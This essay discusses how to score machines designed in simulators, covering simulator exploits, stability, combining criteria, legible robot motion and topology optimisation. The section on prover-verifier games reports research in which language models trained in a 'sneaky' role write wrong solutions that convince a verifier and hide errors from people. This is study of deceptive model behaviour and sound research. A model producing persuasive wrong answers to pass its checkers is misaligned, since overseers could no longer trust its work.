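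Changing a few of the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844. The number of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36 on a score that also rewards short routes. Kadian and colleagues chose the settings to maximize the correlation, so the correlation might be lower for new programs. Even so, their results indicate that correcting a few specific errors can make a poor simulator a good guide.

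### What a suspicion is worth

Suppose a search produces 30 top-scoring designs. Ten really work, and the other 20 exploit flaws in the simulator. An engineer who doesn't know which are which looks at all 30 and flags those that look wrong.

| | Really work | Exploits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| All designs | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The engineer's intuition is informative. Of the designs the engineer did not flag, 56% work, compared with 24% of the flagged ones. Rejecting everything flagged raises the share of working designs from 33% to 56%, but it also discards half of the working designs and leaves four exploits among the nine designs kept.

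It makes more sense to use the flags to decide what to test first. Testing the nine unflagged designs finds five that work, or one for every 1.8 tests, while testing the 21 flagged designs finds the other five, or one for every 4.2 tests. Someone who needs only one working machine can stop after the first nine tests, but anyone who wants the best machine should continue, because it may well be among the designs that look wrong.

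The value of a flag also depends on how common exploits are. Suppose the engineer still flags half of the working designs and 80% of the exploits, but the simulator is better and 20 of the 30 designs work. The engineer then flags ten working designs and eight exploits. Rejecting every flagged design would remove more good designs than bad ones, so a flag justifies a further test but not a rejection.

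Some of the suspicions in Lehman and colleagues' collection were mistaken. Hodjat's team evolved a set of rules for passing on a selected input signal, and the result had fewer rules than seemed possible. The team assumed it was an exploit, but when they tested the rules on every possible input, the output was always right. The set needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system applied them.

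Watson and Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light. Many of the robots spun their way there instead of steering smoothly. Spinning looks inefficient, but it still worked at high motor speeds, when the conventional robots could not correct their course in time. The spinning robots were also less likely to get stuck in corners.

### Testing a design that looks wrong

The right test depends on what might be wrong. The table gives the likely result of three tests on designs like those above.

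| Possible fault | Change the conditions slightly | Use a second simulator | Build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong physics, as with the twitching swimmers | May reveal it | Reveals it unless both share the error | Reveals it |
| Missing limit, as with the tendons | Unlikely to reveal it | Reveals it only if the limit is included | Reveals it |
| Incomplete score, as with the falling creatures | Unlikely to reveal it | Does not reveal it | Reveals it only if someone watches |
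| Narrow test, as with Thompson's circuit | Reveals it | Depends on the conditions simulated | Reveals it only with several copies or conditions |

Changing the conditions is usually the easiest test. A designer can make the boulder 2% heavier, move the pivot by a millimetre or add some friction, and run the simulation again. If an 80 m throw drops to 15 m, the design depends on a coincidence, which may be a simulator error or a real but delicate mechanism. Thompson proposed testing circuits in a similar way, by scoring each one on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

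Jakobi suggested in 1997 that designers add random noise to the parts of a simulation they don't trust, so that a search can't exploit those parts. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, object that there is no general method for deciding where to add the noise or how much, which is hard to know for a walking robot, for example.

A second simulator can be the same program with finer time steps. For the weight that bounces ten times a second, halving the step cuts the false growth in energy from a factor of 51 to a factor of 7. A result that changes this much with the step size can't be trusted. A sound design should score about the same in both simulators. If both treat motors as weightless, however, their agreement is no evidence that a robot that needs an enormous motor would work.

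Building the machine settles most questions about physics, but a creature that scores well in simulation by falling over would do the same in reality. The quickest way to find this fault in the score is to watch the machine and check whether it does what people wanted.

Building every candidate is rarely practical, so Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed the *transferability approach*, which uses a few physical tests to learn where a simulator is wrong. They tried it on a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two adjustable numbers. Without this method, the best gaits they evolved covered an average of 1,294 mm in ten seconds in simulation, but only 411 mm on the real robot. The simulator was bad at modelling slipping feet and unstable gaits.

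The simulator was not wrong everywhere. Mouret and colleagues ran 5,500 tests in simulation and another 5,500 on the real robot, and found many gaits that covered more than 900 mm in both. A search only had to stay among gaits like these, which the transferability approach does as follows:

1. The program evolves 40 gaits at a time in simulation.
2. Every 20 generations, it picks the gait that differs most from the others, and the researchers run it on the real robot.
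3. They measure how far the robot's real path departs from the simulated one.
4. From these measurements, the program estimates the mismatch for every untested gait, based on how far it travels in simulation, how high the robot's body is and which way the robot ends up facing.
5. The search favours gaits that travel far and have a small estimated mismatch.
6. At the end, the researchers take the fastest gait whose estimated match with reality is good enough.

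The estimate is a weighted average in which similar gaits count more. In a common version, each tested gait has a weight of 1/d², where d measures how different it is from the new one. Suppose one tested gait has a mismatch of 80 cm and a d of 1, and another has a mismatch of 10 cm and a d of 2. Their weights are 1 and 0.25, so the estimated mismatch is (80 + 2.5) / 1.25, or 66 cm, and the new gait looks risky because it resembles the one that failed.

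With about ten physical tests, the method found gaits that performed almost the same in simulation and in reality. They also travelled farther on the real robot than gaits from the other methods tested, including one that evolved gaits directly on the robot with 20 tests. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) describes a gait that covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality. The method missed the best real gait, which covers about 1.5 m, because it avoids regions where the simulator is unreliable, even if they contain good gaits. Ten tests covered a lot of the possibilities because there were only two numbers to adjust. A machine with dozens of parts would probably need many more tests.

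## Putting stability and perceived functionality into the objective

In the 2025 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues propose rewards that cover stability and other factors that shape perceived functionality, as well as task performance. In a later version, they write that objectives may need to balance task performance with criteria such as stability, robustness and interpretability to produce machines that are effective and "human-legible".

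In the 2025 wording, stability matters partly because it makes a machine look functional, so a machine that only looks stable would partly satisfy the objective. In the later wording, stability and robustness are properties of the machine, which a simulator can measure, and only interpretability depends on a viewer. The researchers trained their models only on validity and task performance, so they have no results for either version of the objective.

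A designer might add stability and perceived functionality to the objective in order to get better machines, make machines easier to check, or persuade people to use them. If the aim is better machines, the designer should compare machines designed with and without the added terms, using a test that neither objective included. If the aim is easier checking, the designer should have people inspect a mixture of sound and faulty machines and count the faults they find. If the aim is acceptance, the designer should measure whether people choose the machine and keep using it. Success on one of these tests is weak evidence of success on the others, since a smooth casing could attract buyers while hiding a cracked axle from the mechanic.

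As with business jets, perception can be a legitimate part of a machine's purpose. *Using Dynamic Simulation in the Development of Construction Machinery*, which describes work on Volvo wheel loaders, discusses "operability", which the project had not yet defined. It includes how efficiently the loader completes a work cycle and how well balanced the operator perceives it to be. A driver who feels a loader is about to tip will probably drive it more slowly, even if it is stable.

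### Four meanings of stability

A machine tips over when its centre of mass moves past the edge of its base. On a symmetrical base, it can tilt by up to

tip angle = arctan(half the width of the base / height of the centre of mass).

A catapult with a base 2 m wide can tilt 45 degrees before it falls if its centre of mass is 1 m above the ground, but only 27 degrees if its centre of mass is 2 m up.

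A picture shows the width of a machine's base but not always its centre of mass. Suppose a catapult has a 100 kg frame with its centre of mass at 1 m, and two closed boxes, one at a height of 0.2 m and one at 3 m. The catapult looks the same whichever box holds 300 kg of ballast. But moving the ballast from the lower box to the upper one raises the overall centre of mass from 0.4 m to 2.5 m and reduces the tip angle from 68 degrees to 22 degrees.

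Stability can also mean that a machine recovers after a disturbance. Engineers measure this by pushing the machine and timing how long the effect takes to fade. If a 10-degree wobble halves every two seconds, 1.25 degrees remain after six. Recovery is different from resistance to tipping, since the self-stable bicycle falls over when it stands still but recovers from a push when it rolls.

People also call a machine stable if it holds together. The usual measure is the *safety factor*, the load that would break a part divided by the greatest load it carries in use. A joint that breaks at 900 newtons and carries at most 600 during a throw has a safety factor of 1.5.

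The last meaning is robustness, a steady score across conditions. Suppose one catapult throws 80, 78, 81 and 79 m with four slightly different boulders, and another throws 100, 100, 20 and 100 m. Their averages are almost equal, at 79.5 and 80 m, but only the first is dependable. The Volvo engineers define the conditions broadly, including the operator's experience and the altitude of the workplace, because air pressure affects the engine.

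| Meaning of "stable" | How to measure it | What a picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to tip over | Tilt the machine, or calculate the tip angle | The width of the base, but not hidden weight |
| Recovers after a disturbance | Push it and time the recovery | Very little if the machine has to be moving |
| Holds together | Compare breaking loads with loads in use | Thin beams, but not the forces or a weak joint |
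| Scores steadily | Repeat the test under varied conditions | A delicate balance, but rarely a delicate mechanism |

An onlooker who calls a machine stable is therefore probably judging how easily it would tip over. A reward based on that impression would do little to improve the other three kinds of stability.

BesiegeField already records each machine's orientation and any broken parts, so Zhang and colleagues could reward several kinds of stability without collecting human ratings. For example, they could set V, the validity term in their reward, to zero whenever a part breaks. Whether they should depends on the machine's purpose. A catapult that loses a brace as it releases the boulder may still have thrown well, and the damage matters only if the catapult needs to fire again.

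### What stability can cost

Stability makes sense as an objective only alongside performance. A program that maximised stability alone could produce a catapult whose arm never moves, because such a catapult is hard to tip over, never breaks and gets the same score every time. Stability and performance can also conflict. *A Data-driven Approach to Risk-aware Robust Design* (2025) compares four designs whose ranking by performance is the reverse of their ranking by robustness. The best performer has an 8.8% probability of failure and the worst has 0.9%. A second estimate, which allows for perturbations, puts these at 14.6% and 1.6%.

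Aircraft designers have deliberately given up some stability. In a conventional aircraft, the centre of mass is far enough forward that the nose returns by itself after a gust, and the tail usually pushes down to keep the aircraft level. Suppose an aircraft weighs 100 kilonewtons, its centre of mass is 0.3 m ahead of the point where the wing's lift acts, and its tail is 6 m behind that point. The tail has to push down with 100 × 0.3 / 6 = 5 kilonewtons, so the wing has to lift 105 kilonewtons. At a given speed, the drag from producing lift grows with the square of the lift, so the extra 5 kilonewtons increases this drag on the wing by about 10%.

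Moving the centre of mass back reduces this penalty and makes the aircraft quicker to turn. If it moves too far back, a small disturbance of the nose grows instead of fading. Engineers call this approach *relaxed static stability*. The F-16 fighter, which first flew in the 1970s, uses it and relies on an electronic control system to correct the disturbances continually. A rule that every airframe must recover by itself would have excluded the F-16, so a better rule would require the aircraft and its control system to recover together. The pilot depends on the electronics, which is why the F-16 has backup control channels.

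### Weights, constraints and Pareto sets

How a designer combines criteria can strongly affect which design they choose. In a hypothetical example, a designer is choosing between three catapults, and people have rated each from 1 to 7 on how well it looks like it would work.

| Catapult | Distance when it launches | Rating | Launches that succeed | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 m | 6 | 95% | 57 m |
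| B | 100 m | 2 | 50% | 50 m |
| C | 80 m | 3 | 70% | 56 m |

A design is *Pareto-optimal* if no other available design is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If we ignore the last two columns for now and compare only distance and rating, all three catapults are Pareto-optimal. C throws farther than A and has a better rating than B.

The most common way to combine criteria is a weighted sum:

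total = distance + w × rating,

where w is the number of metres that one rating point is worth. The totals are 60 + 6w for A, 100 + 2w for B and 80 + 3w for C. C beats B only if w is above 20, and it beats A only if w is below 6.7. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects C. It selects B when w is below 10 and A when w is above 10.

On a graph of distance against rating, a straight line from B to A passes through 90 m at a rating of 3, and C lies below it at 80 m. A weighted sum can select a design between the other two only if it lies above that line, so no weight selects C. If C threw 95 m, any weight between 5 and 11.7 would select it. Rejecting C at 80 m makes sense for someone buying a fleet, since three Bs and one A have an average distance of 90 m and an average rating of 3, which is better than four Cs. But someone who needs only one catapult can't get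 that average by mixing designs.

A constraint can select C. If the designer requires a rating of at least 3 and then maximises distance, this excludes B, and C beats A. But the result depends heavily on the threshold. Requiring a rating of 4 selects A and gives up 20 m, while requiring only 2 selects B. A constraint also suits ratings better in that it doesn't assume, as a weighted sum does, that going from 2 to 3 is worth as much as going from 5 to 6.

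Minimizing the largest shortfall also selects C. C's distance is below the best by half the range between the best and worst catapults, and its rating is below the best by three quarters of the range. A and B each have the worst value on one criterion, so their largest shortfall is the whole range.

The designer can also keep every Pareto-optimal design and let somebody choose. This avoids fixing a weight or threshold in advance, but the set grows quickly with the number of criteria. Among 100 designs with unrelated scores, about five are Pareto-optimal on average with two criteria, and about 14 with three. The person choosing may then simply pick the best-looking machine.

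### Measuring robustness instead of asking about it

If a failed launch counts as zero, A has the highest expected distance, at 57 m, even though it has the shortest throw. This result doesn't depend on the ratings. The people who gave A a 6 may have noticed something that makes it reliable, but the success rate already includes that advantage, so adding the rating would count it twice.

Measuring reliability takes many tests. A's expected distance is only 1 m longer than C's, and the designer would need to launch each about 6,000 times for that gap to be twice its standard error. This is feasible in a fast simulator but not in a field. For practical purposes A and C are tied, and a rating could reasonably break the tie.

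The right measure also depends on the consequences of failure and on what the owner needs. If a failed launch damages the machine or endangers its crew, and the owner counts it as a loss of 50 m of throw, the expected values become 54.5 m for A, 25 m for B and 41 m for C. If the owner has a single shot and needs to clear 90 m, B is the only suitable machine.

### Robots that people can predict

Objectives that include an observer have a longer history in robotics. In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished *legible* from *predictable* robot motion. A movement is legible if an observer can work out the robot's goal from the start of the movement, and predictable if an observer who already knows the goal would expect that movement.

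Suppose a robot is reaching for the left of two cups. It opens with a certain direct movement 50% of the time when it wants the left cup and 40% of the time when it wants the right one. An observer who initially thought both cups equally likely and then sees this movement gives the left cup a probability of 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%. A wide swing to the left might occur 20% of the time for the left cup and 2% for the right. This path is less natural, but it makes the robot more legible because it raises the probability to 91%.

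Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, applied a similar idea to the order in which a robot does its tasks. Their robot has to visit several targets, and the observer knows this. It chooses its route so that the first one or two stops make the remaining order as easy as possible to guess. The method assumes that people expect shorter routes, with the probability of each remaining route proportional to

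e^(−β × length),

where a larger β means that people expect the robot to be more efficient. The researchers set β to 1. If the first stop leaves two possible routes of 10.0 and 10.2 units, an observer gives the shorter one a probability of 55%. If a different first stop leaves routes of 10 and 13 units, the figure is 95%. The robot may therefore make a longer journey overall to avoid leaving people in doubt.

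In an online experiment, Fisac and colleagues showed 200 people zero, one or two of the robot's first stops and asked them to predict the rest. After one stop, people predicted best when the robot had planned for an observer who sees one stop. After two stops, they predicted better when the robot had planned for two than when it took the shortest route. The model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.87 with people's success rates. The researchers had selected layouts where they expected large gains from the method, so the benefit would be smaller in an average layout.

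People didn't always like the robot they predicted most accurately. Participants who saw two stops were often confused or frustrated by the opening moves of the robot that planned for two, and one complained of its "weird starting points". A reward based on approval would have missed some of what made this robot useful.

A second experiment tested whether predicting a robot's route helps people do a job. Fourteen people steered a small robot that had to reach the third, fourth and fifth stops before a larger robot did. They succeeded more often when the larger robot took a route that became clear after one stop than when it took the shortest route, and 12 of the 14 preferred working with it. This result is more convincing because the four layouts included some where the online participants had predicted the shortest route better.

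Fisac and colleagues score the robot by whether an observer would correctly predict what it does, so it can't improve its score by pleasing the observer or looking competent. A designer could score catapults the same way by showing people each machine and asking where the boulder will land. The score would still need a performance requirement, because a catapult that obviously can't throw is also predictable.

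### Preferences in structural design

In *topology optimisation*, a program determines where to put material inside a given space, usually to make the stiffest structure from a limited amount. The results are often hard to anticipate, and designers have found several ways to add their own preferences. *TO-Agents* (Stewart, Chen and Ahmed, 2026) describes methods that give chosen regions more weight, making the program more likely to keep material there, and others that fix the number of holes or require a minimum similarity to a designer's sketch.

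The paper's own system takes requests in plain language. A designer asked for tree-like branching in two objects, a phone stand and a beam fixed at one end. A language model that can interpret images looked at each result and changed the program's settings, and a second model scored the branching from 1 to 5. The system ran ten times for each object, with four revisions per run.

For each object, six of ten runs produced at least one design that satisfied the designer. When the researchers removed the images and the record of earlier attempts, only one of ten runs succeeded for the phone stand. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in either direction about 6% of the time. The standard is also generous, because a run needs only one good design to succeed. If each revision independently had a 20% chance of satisfying the designer, 59% of runs would succeed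 without any learning from one revision to the next.

The scoring model was a poor substitute for people. Stewart and colleagues compared it with four human raters using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the model and the raters was 0.14 for the phone stand and −0.06 for the beam, while kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.22 to 0.58. On the beam, the system was therefore following scores that agreed with individual people no better than chance.

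Preferences can also change the engineering problem. In one successful run, the system cut the material allowed from 15% of the available space to 2% to get thinner branches. The program still looked for the stiffest structure at each step, but the stiffest structure possible with 2% can't be stiffer than the stiffest with 15%. The designer got the appearance they asked for partly by giving up stiffness, a trade-off they hadn't mentioned in the request.

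*Generating physically stable and buildable brick structures from text* (Pun et al., 2025) treats stability as a requirement to check. A language model lays toy bricks one at a time, and a physics calculation tests whether the structure would stand. If it wouldn't, the program removes bricks until the structure is stable again and continues from there. The test doesn't depend on whether the structure looks stable to a person.

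### The price of legibility in language models

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can make a program's work easier to check. A language model trained only to get the right answers to school mathematics problems became more accurate, but its written solutions became harder to follow. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

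The researchers then trained the model against a smaller one, the verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct. The training has three parts:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. In a "helpful" role, the larger model earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
3. In a "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier, and the next verifier learns from these.

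After several rounds, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those the model wrote before this training, and the model had become much more accurate. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at about 60%, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correct answers.

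A program in the helpful role earns reward for being convincing only if its answer is right. Kirchner and colleagues also trained programs just to convince the verifier, regardless of correctness. Against early verifiers a thousandth of the size of the larger model, these programs ended up with less than 20% of their answers correct. Verifiers ten times as large withstood every attack after the initial round, at least for the 8,000 steps of training. Rewarding persuasion alone is therefore dangerous with a weak judge, such as a person glancing at an unfamiliar machine.

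Another reason for care is that the same training that makes good work easier to check can also produce a program that hides mistakes well. Over the rounds, people became worse at spotting errors in the solutions written in the sneaky role, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

Kim and Lee avoid most of the loss in accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A *solver* learns only to get the right answer. A *translator* then rewrites the solution so that a verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. During training, the translator loses reward if it makes a wrong answer more convincing than its other attempts. On school mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%. Their version of the earlier method, which uses one model for both jobs, reached 22.3%.

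The comparison may overstate the new method's advantage because the single model could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could explain part of the model's low accuracy. Their result shows that a translator can preserve accuracy, but they did not test whether people find the translated solutions easier to check.

The same division of labour would suit machines. A designer could explain a strange but effective catapult with a cutaway drawing, labels for the heavy parts and a slow-motion simulation of the throw, instead of changing the design until people understand it. The catapult would lose no performance, but the explanation would have to match the machine, just as the translator has to keep the solver's answer.

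### Ratings as a reward, a constraint or a reason to test

The main objection to a perception term is that it rewards appearance, so a designer might spend effort on decorative braces. Its defenders can reply that people notice things the simulator leaves out, such as a tendon that runs through a solid part. The same rating can reward appearance and reflect real flaws, so its usefulness depends largely on how the designer uses it.

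Suppose a workshop can fit panels to catapult B. Each set makes it look more solid and adds one point to its rating, but the extra mass shortens its throw by 5 m. The panels don't prevent any failed launches. If the rating is part of a weighted sum, panels raise the total whenever a rating point is worth more than 5 m. A scores higher than the original B only when a point is worth more than 10 m, so any weight that favors the reliable catapult also favors adding panels to B. B with five sets of panels throws 75 m and has a rating of 7. With a weight of 15, it scores 180, against 150 for A.

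Making the rating a constraint limits the damage, because if the designer requires a rating of 3, B needs only one set of panels, and more would just shorten its throw. But with that one set, B throws 95 m and beats C, even though half of its launches still fail. A constraint would also make rewards rarer in training, and most of the catapults from Zhang and colleagues' trained model were already invalid.

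A designer can instead use a low rating as a reason to test a machine more thoroughly. This fits the evidence from simulator exploits, where a suspicious look was often a good reason to test a design but a poor reason to reject it. Suppose every catapult rated below 4 must launch successfully at least nine times in ten. B has a 1% chance of passing and C has 15%, while A would have a 91% chance if it had to take the test. A strange-looking catapult that launches reliably would probably pass.

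Even then, the panels would help B if they raised its rating above 4, because it would skip the test. The designer should therefore also test some highly rated machines, chosen at random, and keep the ratings out of the reward. The results would show whether ratings predict failures that the simulated score and the measured robustness miss. If they don't, the designer can stop collecting ratings, at least for improving the machines.

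Using ratings only to decide on tests does not make machines more acceptable to their users. If acceptance is part of the purpose, designers can reasonably require a minimum rating, provided they apply it to machines that have already passed their tests. The ratings should come from people who had no part in the design, preferably after they have used the machine. An operator who has driven a wheel loader for a day can report how well balanced it feels under load, which a picture can't show.
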